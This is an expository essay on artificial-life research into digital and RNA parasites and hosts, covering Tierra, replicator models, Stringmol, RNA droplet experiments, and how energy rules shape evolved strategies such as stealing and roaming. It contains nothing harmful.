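In his 1993 essay, Ray describes hosts that trick their parasites and social creatures whose trust cheaters violate. This language makes the story easy to follow, but no program in Tierra can represent another program's behaviour. The "trust" is a jump to a template in another program's code, and the "trick" is an overwritten register. Mutation produced variants of the jumps and the measuring routine, and some variants left more copies when certain other programs were nearby.

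The sequence from the first parasite to the cheaters took about a billion executed instructions, and not every run went through every stage. In his 1994 summary, Ray writes that immunity evolved in "some runs" and hyperparasites "sometimes", but he does not give the proportions.

### Tests with evolution switched off

The effect of a parasite on a community is hard to isolate while the hosts keep evolving, so Ray ran some communities with the mutation rate set to zero. To his surprise, they continued to evolve. Parasites copy inaccurately and mix pieces of code from different programs, probably because they cannot distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code. To stop this, Ray had to add a rule that offspring must be identical to their parents.

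With that rule in place, the ancestor and 45aaa went through the population cycles that ecologists know from predators and prey. Parasites multiplied while hosts were common, then died off when they could no longer find copy procedures, and the hosts recovered. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe such cycles in their simplest form:

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − *bHP*

d*P*/d*t* = *cHP* − *dP*

Here *H* and *P* are the numbers of hosts and parasites, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants. Parasites increase only while *H* is greater than *d*/*c*, and hosts increase only while *P* is less than *a*/*b*. In Tierra, the loss term *bHP* has to stand for hosts crowded out of memory, because parasites do not consume hosts.

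Ray also let hosts of different lengths compete without parasites, under settings that favoured short programs. Programs of lengths 79 and 80 were evenly matched and settled into a stable cycle. Those of length 93 died out against those of length 79 after about six million instructions. A program of length 89 that needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself died out in under one million.

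Ray then put hosts of 20 different lengths together. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the experiment with the parasite 45aaa added, 15 host lengths and the parasite remained after the same number of instructions.

Ray writes that this "seems to be" a keystone effect, in which one species allows many others to coexist. He is right to be cautious, because he reports a single comparison with a single type of parasite. Chance affects which programs survive, so it would take several runs with and without the parasite to know how much of the gap between 8 and 15 hosts was due to it.

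The mechanism is also uncertain. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* (1994), Ray describes a theory about early life on Earth in which the first herbivores ate mainly the most common algae and so kept any one species from taking over. A parasite in Tierra will likewise run the code of common hosts most often. But running a host's code takes nothing from the host, so it isn't obvious why the common hosts should suffer most. Perhaps the shorter hosts were more susceptible to crowding, or some of the longer ones were partly immune. The parasites also used part of the processor time, which left the hosts fewer generations to eliminate each other. If that kept more of them alive, some of the 15 might have disappeared in a longer run.

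### Does "degenerate" fit?

Zoologists once called parasites degenerate because many had lost organs that their free-living ancestors had. 45aaa is degenerate in that sense, since it is a damaged copy of the ancestor without the ancestor's copying code. Ray counted a system as living if it was self-replicating and capable of open-ended evolution, and 45aaa lacks the first of these abilities.

Ray required organisms to copy themselves so that selection would not depend on his criteria. In most simulations of evolution at the time, the simulator copied the organisms, so the designer had to decide in advance which ones it should copy. Parasites are consistent with Ray's aim even though they do not copy themselves unaided, because other organisms supply the missing code and Ray never has to choose which organisms are copied.

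Losing the ability to reproduce alone is a poor test of degeneracy, because the social programs, which rely on one another, have lost it too. Ray also cut the ancestor by hand into two incomplete programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, each with a different part of the copying code. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership. He did not know whether such pairs had ever evolved naturally.

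Ray had hoped the community would grow more diverse and complex, and it did become much more diverse. One run of 526 million instructions produced programs of 366 different lengths, 93 of which reached populations of at least five. A run of 2.56 billion instructions produced 1,180 lengths, 367 of which reached that number. These counts overstate the variety of behaviour, because two programs of different lengths may behave in the same way. Still, parasites, immune hosts, hyperparasites and cheaters use different strategies, and all of them descended from one program that made no use of its neighbours.

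The evidence for complexity is weaker. Ray's best example is a copy loop that repeats its working steps three times per pass, which saves time on checking and jumping. It appeared at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, and it speeds up copying but has no obvious connection to parasites. Ray described his communities as showing open-ended evolution, but Channon's later test sets a stricter standard.

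Ray never treated the parasites as a failure. He argued that Tierra's physical environment offered little to adapt to, since memory was uniform and the scheduler allocated processor time fairly evenly. Selection predictably favoured faster copying, but much of the remaining evolution was adaptation to other organisms. In Ray's words, the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". At first, a program's reproductive success depended mainly on how efficiently it copied itself. Once parasites appeared, it also depended on whether a neighbour could use its copy procedure, and once hyperparasites appeared, on what happened to a processor that entered another program's code.

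Lehman and colleagues likewise list Tierra's parasites under convergence with biology, not among their examples of misspecified fitness functions. But Ray's verdict depended on what he wanted from the simulation. In the 1994 paper he notes that freely evolving digital organisms do no "useful work", and proposes breeding them for practical tasks as people breed dogs and cattle. By that standard, 45aaa is no worse than the ancestor, which only copies itself.

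## Are parasites bound to appear?

The near-match between two of Ray's templates explains how quickly parasites appeared in Tierra, but probably not why they appeared at all. Parasites also arose in Barricelli's rows of numbers, in simulated chemistries and in test tubes of RNA. Some biologists argue that replicators will produce parasites almost anywhere, and they have strong reasons to expect parasites to arise and spread. The effect on the hosts is harder to predict. In many experiments some replicators survive, although the simplest equations predict that all of them die out.

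### Why the parasites' share grows

Suppose that replicators meet at random in a well-mixed population, and that a host copies whatever it meets. Let *x* be the number of hosts and *y* the number of parasites, which hosts can copy but which copy nothing themselves. New hosts appear when a host meets a host, at a rate proportional to *x*². New parasites appear when a host meets a parasite, at a rate proportional to *xy*. If both kinds disappear at the same rate *φ*, then

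d*x*/d*t* = *kx*² − *φx*

d*y*/d*t* = *k*′*xy* − *φy*

where *k* and *k*′ measure how fast hosts copy hosts and parasites. The ratio of parasites to hosts, *r* = *y*/*x*, changes at the rate

d*r*/d*t* = *r*[(*k*′*x* − *φ*) − (*kx* − *φ*)] = (*k*′ − *k*)*xr*.

The loss rate cancels out, so removing everything faster does not help the hosts. As long as any hosts remain, the ratio grows whenever *k*′ is greater than *k*.

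Suppose that copying time is proportional to length, and that hosts have 80 instructions and parasites 45, like Tierra's ancestor and its first parasite. Then *k*′/*k* = 80/45, or about 1.78. Let the total population stay fixed at 1, and let one unit of time be 1/*k*, the average time a host takes to make one copy when everyone is a host. Since *x* = 1/(1 + *r*), the equation then has the solution

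ln *r* + *r* = 0.78*t* + constant.

If there is one parasite per 1,000 hosts at the start, the parasites equal the hosts in number after about 10 units of time. They take another 15 units to outnumber the hosts ten to one, and 120 more to reach a hundred to one, because fewer hosts are left to do the copying.

Keeping the total fixed makes the outcome look milder than it would usually be, because *φ* has to fall as copying slows down. If replicators decay at a constant rate *d* and compete for limited resources, hosts need *kx* to exceed *d* to replace themselves. Once parasites crowd them below that level, the hosts die out, and the parasites follow because nothing can copy them.

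Tierra differs from this model. Its hosts copy themselves without a partner, so the term *kx*² becomes *kx*, where *x* is the hosts' share of the population. A parasite still needs a host. The ratio now changes at the rate (*k*′*x* − *k*)*r*, and parasites gain only while *x* is above *k*/*k*′ = 45/80, or 56%. They can therefore invade but not replace the hosts, which fits what Ray saw. Tierra is also only partly mixed, and its parasites use their own processor time, whereas a molecule copying a parasite cannot serve as a template.

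### The case against parasite-free states

The equations assume that a parasite already exists. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that one will always appear. They consider a replicator that encodes a replicase, the molecule that does the copying, and also carries a signal by which the replicase recognises what to copy. In known organisms and viruses, the signal is much shorter than the genes. A copying error that deletes part of the replicase code therefore tends to leave a shorter sequence that the replicase still recognises, and copies faster.

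A replicator could block parasites if its replicase checked the whole sequence, so that a deletion anywhere would stop the copying. Koonin and colleagues argue that such protection cannot last. When there are no parasites, checking only lowers fitness, so variants that check less will replace those that check everything, and parasites can then invade.

An appendix to the paper applies the same reasoning to defences in general. A defence of efficiency *e* divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + *e* and the host's by 1 + *αe*, where *α* measures the cost. If hosts and parasites decay equally fast, a parasite with *q* times the host's copying rate fails to invade only when

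(1 + *e*)/(1 + *αe*) > *q*.

With *q* = 1.78 and an invented value of *α* = 0.1, the defence works if *e* is above about 0.95, and it slows the hosts' copying by about 9%. The left side cannot exceed 1/*α*, so with this *α* no defence would stop a parasite that copies more than ten times as fast as the host.

The claim that selection will remove a burdensome defence is a weaker step in this argument than it looks, because the burden must fall on the replicators that carry the defence. When replicators copy one another at random, a faster replicase speeds up the copying of all templates alike. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009), in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, note that selection among individual replicators favours better templates but not better copiers. So in a well-mixed population, an unneeded defence might disappear more through random mutation than through selection.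 Koonin and colleagues also rely on random mutation, since no finite population can keep a feature intact indefinitely if losing it does no harm.

In a referee report published by the journal, Eric van Nimwegen accepted the evolutionary argument but rejected the physics behind it. Koonin and colleagues had attributed the burden of defence to Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Van Nimwegen replied that replicators use energy constantly, and that the bacterium *E. coli* makes an error in only about one of every thousand genome copies, so accuracy can't take much energy. He also suggested that fully defended hosts might coexist with poorly defended mutants on which the parasites live. Koonin and colleagues saw no evidence for such a mixture and kept the physical argument, but they changed "thermodynamic" to "evolutionary" in the title and acknowledged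 that they had not proved the claim mathematically. The evolutionary argument doesn't need Landauer's principle, because it works if defence reduces a replicator's fitness for any reason. It does need a recognition signal that is separable from the rest of the replicator and that still works after small changes.

The title's other claim, that parasites will persist, is harder to show. In *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018), a group that included all three earlier authors, analysed the same equations in full. They found no state in which hosts and parasites coexist, except at one exact balance of rates. A weak parasite dies out, and a strong one drives both populations to zero. Making the parasite more harmful produced only unstable coexistence. Stable coexistence became possible when the parasite's growth depended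 on the number of hosts but not on the shared resource, as with a small virus that takes everything it needs from its cell.

### Hosts with neighbours

Most of these difficulties come from mixing. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* (Takeuchi and Hogeweg, 2008) simulates replicators as strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, on a 512 by 512 grid. Each strand is 50 bases long. Its folded shape determines whether it can copy others, and its loose ends determine which strands it binds to. When Takeuchi and Hogeweg mixed the strands thoroughly, every population soon died out. But if strands could react only with their neighbours, populations that survived the first few thousand steps did not die out, except perhaps at extremely low mutation rates. Most of these runs lasted about 500,000 steps.

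The hosts survived by forming travelling waves. Hosts at the front of a wave spread into empty squares, and parasites followed and exploited them. When the parasites had used up the local hosts, they died and left empty squares for other hosts to enter. A successful parasite in a well-mixed population harms hosts everywhere, but on a grid most of the damage stays near the parasite and its descendants.

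In their 2009 study, Takeuchi and Hogeweg followed individual waves. The parasites within a wave became more harmful over time, as the equations for a mixed population predict. New waves usually began when a few hosts escaped the parasites behind them. This happened more often where the parasites were weak, so waves with weak parasites produced more new waves, which counteracted the selection for stronger parasites within each wave. The parasites did not become harmless, because very weak ones left little empty space between waves, which allowed stronger ones to spread.

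Enclosing replicators in small compartments has a similar effect. When Takeuchi and Hogeweg placed the same molecules in simulated vesicles that grew and divided, harmful parasites spread within individual vesicles, but those vesicles left fewer descendants. In *Simulating the origins of life* (2017), Szostak, Synak and colleagues built a spatial model based on Takeuchi and Hogeweg's work and confirmed that parasites and hosts can coexist in it.

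Parasites could even help a new kind of host become established. In the 2008 model, the original hosts bound their templates through loose ends rich in the base C, and a parasite evolved that bound to these hosts particularly well. A second type of host, with loose ends that the parasite could not easily exploit, became established only after that. The original hosts outcompeted the new type where the parasite was absent but lost to it where the parasite was common, so both survived. At a lower mutation rate, another parasite evolved that exploited the second host.

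### Defences in Stringmol

Strands in these models have a fixed length and copy each other in a single step, so hosts cannot evolve a different way of copying. They can in Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which every molecule is a short program written as a string of symbols. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) placed 100 copies of a hand-written replicator, 65 symbols long, on grids of 12,500 cells. Two neighbouring strings can bind if parts of their sequences match, and the pair then runs as one program. A Stringmol replicator copies its partner and not itself, as the *x*² term in the equations assumes. The original replicator does this symbol by symbol and releases the copy into an empty cell nearby. Copying errors change, insert or delete single symbols, and strings decay at random. The simulation does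 not score the strings.

Hickinbotham and colleagues started 20 runs, and parasites appeared almost immediately. Twelve populations died out, and eight were still alive after two million time steps. In about half of the runs, fast parasites wiped out the population early. In populations that lasted long enough to form travelling waves, space improved the hosts' chances, and evolution could continue.

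Replicators became shorter at first, which narrowed the parasites' advantage. Hickinbotham and colleagues also found three less obvious defences in all the runs. One was a change in how replicators bound to each other. The original replicators bound through two complementary sites, so a parasite could carry just one of them and avoid binding to other parasites. Later replicators bound through symbols that match themselves. Parasites with those symbols also bound to each other, which kept them away from replicators.

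Another defence was to copy more slowly. Before copying its partner, the program overwrote itself with its own code, symbol by symbol. This delayed the copying of replicators and parasites by the same amount. With the lengths from the earlier example, a host that first rewrites its own 80 symbols takes 160 steps to copy a host and 125 to copy a parasite, so the parasite's advantage falls from 1.78 to 1.28. Rewriting every symbol also roughly doubled the mutation rate.

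Replicators also came to depend on code in the partner. Partway through the program, execution moved to the partner's string, and copying started only if an instruction there moved it back. Parasites that lacked this instruction were not copied, and they stayed bound for a long time, which kept them from exploiting other replicators. But replicators with the instruction soon produced mutant offspring that kept it but lost the copying code. More such checks then evolved. In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined most closely, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic when the population was at its largest. By then, parasites needed so much code to pass the checks that they were not much shorter than replicators.

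Once parasites had become rare in this run, replicators with simpler checks took over and parasites returned. Koonin and colleagues predicted this loss of defences. Selection may also cause it more easily on a grid, where a replicator's neighbours are often its relatives and share the benefit of faster copying.

New Stringmol parasites nearly always came directly from replicators, not from older parasites. Removing every parasite from the grid would therefore have protected the replicators only until a mutation turned one of their copies into a new parasite.

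### Parasites in the test tube

Laboratory chemistry offers a test that does not depend on a programmer's rules. In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman's group let viral RNA replicate in test tubes and repeatedly transferred some of it to fresh solution. The RNA grew shorter and shorter. Koonin and colleagues based their deletion mechanism on this result, and they describe the final molecules as close to the ultimate parasite, one that consists only of a recognition signal. But the experimenters supplied the replicase, so RNA that lost the gene for it had no hosts to harm. The experiments show selection for short molecules, but not how such molecules affect a population that must make its own replicase.

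Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Japan built a system in which the host RNA has to encode an essential part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies it. The host is about 2,040 nucleotides (the units of its sequence) long, and the solution around it contains the machinery that bacteria use to make proteins. In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020) enclosed this mixture in oil-coated droplets about two thousandths of a millimetre wide. Every five hours they replaced 80% of the droplets with fresh ones and stirred them, which made droplets fuse and divide. They started with identical hosts and no parasites, and within two rounds they detected a parasite of about 220 nucleotides that had lost the whole replicase gene.

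The host population survived all 120 rounds (600 hours) of the experiment. At first, host and parasite numbers rose and fell in turn. Then the hosts became more resistant, and two new types of parasite appeared. Furubayashi and colleagues mixed selected hosts and parasites in equal amounts and measured how much each had multiplied after three hours. The table shows the results for the parasites.

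| | **Original host** | **Host from round 99** | **Host from round 115** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parasite from round 13** | about 200-fold | negligible | not reported |
| **Parasite from round 99** | not reported | about 20-fold | less than 2-fold |
| **Parasite from round 115** | not reported | hardly any | about 20-fold |

The original host multiplied less than twofold alongside the first parasite, while the host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold.

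The two new types of parasite, about 1,070 and 510 nucleotides long, were both longer than the first. Furubayashi and colleagues suggest that the hosts' replicases had come to favour templates with a recognition site in the middle of the replicase gene, and that the new parasites had kept part of this site. If so, being short was no longer enough for a parasite to succeed, much as in Stringmol. Unlike the parasites in Stringmol, however, the first type also persisted as a separate lineage.

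All of these results come from one long experiment. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) reports its continuation to 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours. By the end, three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted, and their shares had been fairly stable for about 50 rounds. One host's replicase copied all five lineages. Another host still carried a working replicase gene but relied largely on that shared replicase, so the distinction between host and parasite had become less sharp.

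Mizuuchi and colleagues ran two more experiments, in which several lineages again came to coexist. Both began with droplets from round 76 of the first experiment, when the population had already been evolving with parasites for a long time. These experiments support the finding that hosts and parasites can coexist, but they are not independent tests of whether parasites appear.

### Replicators from random code

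People designed the first replicators in Tierra, Stringmol and Ichihashi's droplets, and might have built in a weakness without noticing. Replicators that arise on their own would better test whether parasites are bound to appear. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported that self-replicating programs emerged from random programs in variants of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. According to Ashford and colleagues, this happened through interaction alone, without an explicit score.

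In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) obtained replicators in a similar way from code for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. They started with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each. Each round, the simulator joined programs in pairs, ran both members of each pair at once, and separated them. A program reproduced by overwriting its partner with its own code. A person can write an efficient replicator in 11 bytes, but the odds of drawing any particular 11-byte sequence are about one in 3 × 10²⁶. The first replicators are therefore presumably cruder, or there are a great many ways to write one.

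Parasites like Tierra's seem possible in this world. Each program has its own processor, and a processor that reaches the end of its own code continues into the partner's. It could in principle run the partner's copying routine and overwrite the partner with a program that lacks one. But every program is 32 bytes long, so a parasite could not gain an advantage by being shorter overall. Jha and colleagues mainly study a different kind of exploitation, and use "parasitic" for programs that steal energy from their partners. Their results on stealing do not show how often programs lose their copying code and use another program's. Barricelli's number worlds are better evidence on this point, because nobody designed their hosts or parasites.

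Replicators themselves are not guaranteed, even in a world that can carry out any computation. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves this with a counterexample. Small computing heads move along a row of cells that follow fixed local rules. A head marks every cell it leaves, and any head that reaches a cell marked by another head stops. Each head can compute whatever a computer can, but no information passes between heads, so no pattern with any activity of its own can go on multiplying. The rule that stops replication here would also stop parasites, which have to reach another replicator's code or copying machinery.

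### What "bound to appear" means

Where replicators exist, a parasite can invade only if its hosts can copy something other than an exact, complete replicator, some mutation produces a suitable template, and hosts copy that template faster than they copy each other. Given enough births, the mutation is very likely. In Tierra, at one suitable error per 5,000 births, the chance that 20,000 births include none is about 2%. But the mutation could easily fail to appear in a short run with a small population, and a newborn parasite may decay before it meets a host.

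High mutation rates can keep parasites from establishing themselves. At the highest rates in Takeuchi and Hogeweg's 2008 model, strands that had lost the ability to copy kept appearing but never formed a lineage of their own. A new parasite has only a small advantage at first, and frequent harmful mutations cancel that advantage. When Takeuchi and Hogeweg introduced a parasite that had already adapted under a lower mutation rate, it could survive at a rate slightly too high for it to have evolved.

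Parasites that copy themselves faster may also fail to persist when groups of replicators compete. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* describes simulated cells that need several different genes for their metabolism. Parasitic genes, which contributed nothing, started as a quarter of all gene copies and replicated 50% faster than the useful ones. Their share began to fall in the second generation, and they had practically disappeared after about 16 generations. Cell division distributes the genes at random, so some daughter cells receive few parasites, and those cells do better. Parasites and useful genes did not coexist under any of the conditions tested.

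Parasites can invade without causing collapse. In the equations, collapse follows when hosts depend on meeting other hosts, mixing brings parasites to all of them, and no effective defence evolves in time. Hosts that copy themselves, as in Tierra, don't depend on meeting others, and grids and droplets reduce mixing. A parasite may also become useful to its host. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) proposes that the earliest genes may have started as selfish replicators inside primitive cells that had no genes of their own, and later evolved into partners that the cells reproduced along with themselves.

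## How do energy rules decide which strategy wins?

A parasite can spread when hosts copy it faster than they copy one another. But copying takes energy, as do moving, eating and running a brain, so a designer can change which strategy leaves the most offspring by changing how organisms gain or lose energy, sometimes by adjusting a single number.

### When roaming beats resting

An organism that roams uses more energy than one that rests, so it needs more food or more matings to leave as many offspring. Suppose that a roamer eats *F*ᵣ items of food per time step and a stayer eats *F*ₛ, that they mate *M*ᵣ and *M*ₛ times per step, and that each item contains energy *g*. Let *k* be the extra energy that roaming uses per step, and let *v* be the amount of energy that would add as many surviving offspring as one mating. Roaming spreads if

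*g*(*F*ᵣ − *F*ₛ) + *v*(*M*ᵣ − *M*ₛ) > *k*.

A fixed *v* is a simplification, because an organism needs both energy and a partner to breed, so the value of each depends on whether it has the other.

The table uses invented figures, with *g* = 10 and *k* = 1. A roamer enters a new patch at every step, while a stayer eats only what regrows where it sits. Both mate equally often.

| Food | Chance of food in a new patch (*F*ᵣ) | Chance of regrowth in the same patch (*F*ₛ) | Extra food energy from roaming | Gain after the cost of moving |
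|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce** | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| **Moderate** | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| **Plentiful** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Roaming wins only when food is neither scarce nor plentiful (the middle row). Where food is scarce, a creature that roams uses more energy than it finds, and where food is plentiful, one that stays put eats almost as well without moving. A designer who reduces the food supply to get rid of sedentary creatures may therefore end up favouring them.

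Access to mates can also decide whether staying or roaming wins. If stayers in a colony mate every 25 steps, roamers mate every 100, and *v* is 50, the mating term is 50 × (0.01 − 0.04) = −1.5. This cancels the gain from roaming in the moderate world, which fits Yaeger's conclusion that the indolent cannibals stayed together mainly for mates.

Food availability also changes as the population eats. With regrowth at 0.05 and equal mating, roaming loses its advantage over staying once grazing has cut the chance of food in a new patch to 0.15. Successful roamers could reduce the food to that level themselves, and stayers could then invade.

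### Processor time in Tierra

In Tierra, processor time serves as energy, and a single setting, the "slicer power" *p*, determines how much a program gets. Ray made the number of instructions a program executes per turn proportional to its length *L* raised to the power *p*. Copying time is roughly proportional to *L*, so births per turn are proportional to *L*ᵖ/*L*, or *L*ᵖ⁻¹. The first parasite, with 45 instructions, therefore has roughly (45/80)ᵖ⁻¹ times as many births per turn as its 80-instruction host.

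| Slicer power | Parasite's copying rate relative to the host's |
|---|---|
| **0** (equal turns for all) | 1.78 |
| **0.5** | 1.33 |
| **1** (size-neutral) | 1.00 |
| **1.5** | 0.75 |

At a power of 1, the parasite has lost its advantage in speed but still needs a host nearby.

The runs went the way the ratios suggest. When the setting favoured small programs, small parasites multiplied, and the communities of hosts, parasites and hyperparasites developed around them. When it favoured large programs, genomes usually grew in small increments until they levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run they grew past 23,000 instructions, apparently without limit. Ray notes that these programs were more than copies joined end to end. But under this rule a longer program gets more processor time whatever its extra code does, so length is weak evidence of new abilities.

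Under the size-neutral rule, programs with lengths in the 80s dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs with lengths of about 400 to 800 took over. Among these larger programs, too, one or two lengths dominated for long periods, separated by short periods of rapid change.

Tierra isolates the effect of energy rules better than most cases because the slicer power changes the advantage of size without changing any program's code. But in the long size-neutral runs, Ray also let programs search up to 10,000 instructions away for a matching template, instead of the usual 200 to 400, so that large programs could evolve if they had some advantage.

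Growth in program length could be fatal to a community. Two communities died out soon after their dominant program lengths rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, while the mutation rate stayed the same. At one error per 1,000 instructions copied, a 1,000-instruction program averages one error per birth, compared with 0.08 for the ancestor. Ray suggests that copying errors may have "melted" the genomes.

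### A world in which stealing pays

Jha and colleagues let programs steal energy from each other in their Z80 world, where each program reproduces by overwriting its partner.

Each program receives 24 units of energy per round, can store up to 255, and uses one unit for every instruction it executes. Energy also determines speed. If two partners hold *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first executes the next instruction with probability *E*₁/(*E*₁ + *E*₂), so a program with 200 units whose partner has 50 executes about four of every five instructions. An added instruction, STEAL, tries to remove an amount *δ* from the partner. The program that executes STEAL receives only a fraction *α* = 0.8 of the energy removed, and the rest disappears.

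Suppose copying takes *L* = 11 instructions that each use *c* = 1 unit of energy, and a steal removes *δ* = 16 units. A program that copies itself without stealing gains 24 − 11 = 13 units in the round. If it steals once, it gains another 0.8 × 16 = 12.8, and if its partner steals from it once, it loses 16.

| Energy gained by the program | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program does not steal** | 13 | −3 |
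| **Program steals** | 25.8 | 9.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Stealing adds 12.8 units against either kind of partner, but two stealers end up with 9.8 each, compared with 13 each if neither steals. If energy translated directly into offspring in a well-mixed population, stealers would take over.

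Stealing stayed rare when Jha and colleagues ran well-mixed populations for six million rounds, both with several fixed values of *δ* and in a version where programs could set the amount themselves. The researchers call programs that copy themselves without stealing "cooperative", although these programs still destroy their partners' code.

### Why stealing stayed rare

The table leaves out what happens to the partner's energy. In the theoretical version of this world, a program that overwrites its partner replaces it with a copy of itself, which inherits the partner's remaining energy. A program that steals 16 units and then overwrites its victim has gained 12.8 for itself and taken 16 from its own offspring. Together they are 3.2 units worse off than if it had not stolen. Stealing can still help if it makes the program fast enough to win a contest it would have lost, or if it stops the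 partner from copying.

Jha and colleagues put more weight on starvation. A program that steals with every instruction it copies drains 1 + (1 − *α*)*δ* units from the pair each time. If the two partners have only this round's energy, 2*ε* = 48 units, they run out before the copy is complete when

2*ε* < *L*(1 + (1 − *α*)*δ*).

These figures give a limit of *δ* ≈ 16.8. This limit applies only to programs with little stored energy, and to a thief that steals much more often than the one in the payoff table, which steals once per round. Two partners with full stores hold 510 units together, which raises the limit to about 227. The formula also overstates the waste if a steal takes no more than the partner has, because a partner with 24 units cannot lose 16 units eleven times.

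Another proposed mechanism is that draining energy slows both programs and exposes them to more mutations. In the theoretical model, each step takes 1/(total energy) units of time, and a program survives mutation with probability e^(−*μT*), where *T* is the time the pair takes. For *δ* = 16, two non-stealing programs take about 0.604 units of time to finish copying, and a stealer takes at least 0.598. At a mutation rate of 1/128, either would survive about 99.5% of the time, so this effect explains very little at that setting.

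The timing of reproduction seems more important. Jha and colleagues tested the effect of timing in a simpler model with 1,000 agents that play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. One member of each pair also replaces the other's strategy with its own, and the member with more energy is more likely to do so. Defectors took over when the model compared energies after the game, but cooperators took over when it compared them before the game, even if the replacement came afterwards.

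Energy stays with a position when the strategy there changes. If a cooperator wins the right to replace a defector before the defector takes energy from it, that energy ends up with a second cooperator. Stealing then gives no advantage within the pair, while pairs of cooperators grow richer than pairs of defectors and win more of their later contests. When the order of these two steps could evolve along with the strategy, cooperation took over if mutual defection destroyed energy or left it unchanged, and kept a substantial share of the population even if mutual defection added energy.

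The Z80 programs have no fixed timing rule, because copying and stealing happen in the same stretch of execution. Jha and colleagues show one encounter in detail. A non-stealing program starts with 200 units against a stealer's 157 and falls behind after two steals, but it wins because it has already begun to overwrite the stealer's code. A single encounter cannot show how often this mechanism decides the outcome.

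### Mutation, efficiency and unequal energy

Stealing might stay rare only because frequent mutation breaks the STEAL instruction. To check this, Jha and colleagues switched mutation off, added working replicators to 1% of a random population, and separately added the STEAL instruction to 1%. After a million rounds, stealers still made up less than 20% of the population. Stealing was much less common at *δ* = 32 than at *δ* = 16, as expected from the starvation limit of 16.8.

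A broader set of runs fits that prediction poorly. In these runs, Jha and colleagues made STEAL a one-byte instruction, which is easier to evolve and harder to break. They combined six values of *δ* with four efficiencies and ran each combination ten times. They do not say these runs were free of mutation. The table averages the results over the efficiencies.

| Amount removed per steal (*δ*) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
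|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of stealers** | 11% | 17% | 31% | 8% | 23% | 30% |

Stealers were about as common at 64 as at 16. If starvation decided the outcome, they should have been rarest at 64, where three of the four efficiencies are far beyond the limit. Efficiency alone made little difference, with stealers' shares between 17% and 21%. Stealers were a minority in every row of the data, but neither wasted energy nor the starvation formula explains the pattern.

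Stealing did spread to a large part of the population in one variant with *δ* fixed at 16. In this variant, the richer program always ran first, instead of having better odds at each step, and programs met only their neighbours. Programs with more than 128 units of energy also stopped receiving it from the environment, so they could gain more only from other programs. The programs were less complex than in runs where the order was random.

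Which strategy wins also depends on which program supplies the energy for an instruction. Normally the simulator takes it from the program whose processor executes the instruction. In runs without STEAL, Jha and colleagues instead took it from the program whose memory the processor was using. Programs then evolved to move their processors into the partner's memory and do the copying from there, using the partner's energy. This strategy persisted almost only where programs met their neighbours.

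When energy was distributed equally, stealing stayed rare whether programs met their neighbours or met others at random from the whole population (a well-mixed population), though programs that met neighbours evolved more complex code. When some locations received much more energy than others, well-mixed populations remained simple and low in energy. In populations with local encounters, efficient replicators emerged in the energy-rich areas and later spread into the poorer ones. These populations finished with more energy than the well-mixed ones, by about nine standard deviations.

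All of this depends on a suitable energy supply. Jha and colleagues tried between 12 and 64 units per round before settling on 24. With too little energy, programs starved before they could copy themselves. When there was too much, they got everything they needed from the environment, so how they treated partners hardly mattered.

### What happens when brains use energy?

Neurons use energy in PolyWorld, but Yaeger had not checked whether this made unused parts of the brain shrink. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) directly measured the effect of making neurons use energy. Its agents reproduced according to a score, so the experiment isolates that effect but does not show what it would be under endogenous fitness, where no score determines which agents reproduce.

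Each agent moved for 100 steps around a 20 by 20 grid with ten edible and ten poisonous items, which it could tell apart only by colour. The year had between one and four seasons, each with different colours for food and poison. Evolution shaped the layout of each agent's neural network, and the agent adjusted the network's connections over 1,000 practice episodes before scoring began. Every condition had 20 runs of 400 generations.

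In half of the conditions, all agents lost 0.01 units of energy per step. In the other half, the simulator multiplied this loss by the ratio of the agent's current network size to its starting size of 254 connections and neurons. An edible item provided one unit of energy, and an agent whose network grew by 254 parts lost one more unit per episode. An agent whose network grew by 100 parts had to eat at least 0.39 more items per episode to make up for the added loss.

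The charge led to smaller networks in all four environments. The amount of food the agents collected did not change significantly, although 20 runs could be too few to detect a small loss of performance.

Networks were smaller in worlds with more seasons, but only when larger networks used more energy. Heesom-Green and colleagues attribute this to agents eating less in changing worlds, which leaves less energy to support a large brain. That explanation seems doubtful because agents in this experiment could not run out of energy and lived for the full 100 steps whatever they ate. A more likely reason is that adding neurons increased food intake less when the colours kept changing.

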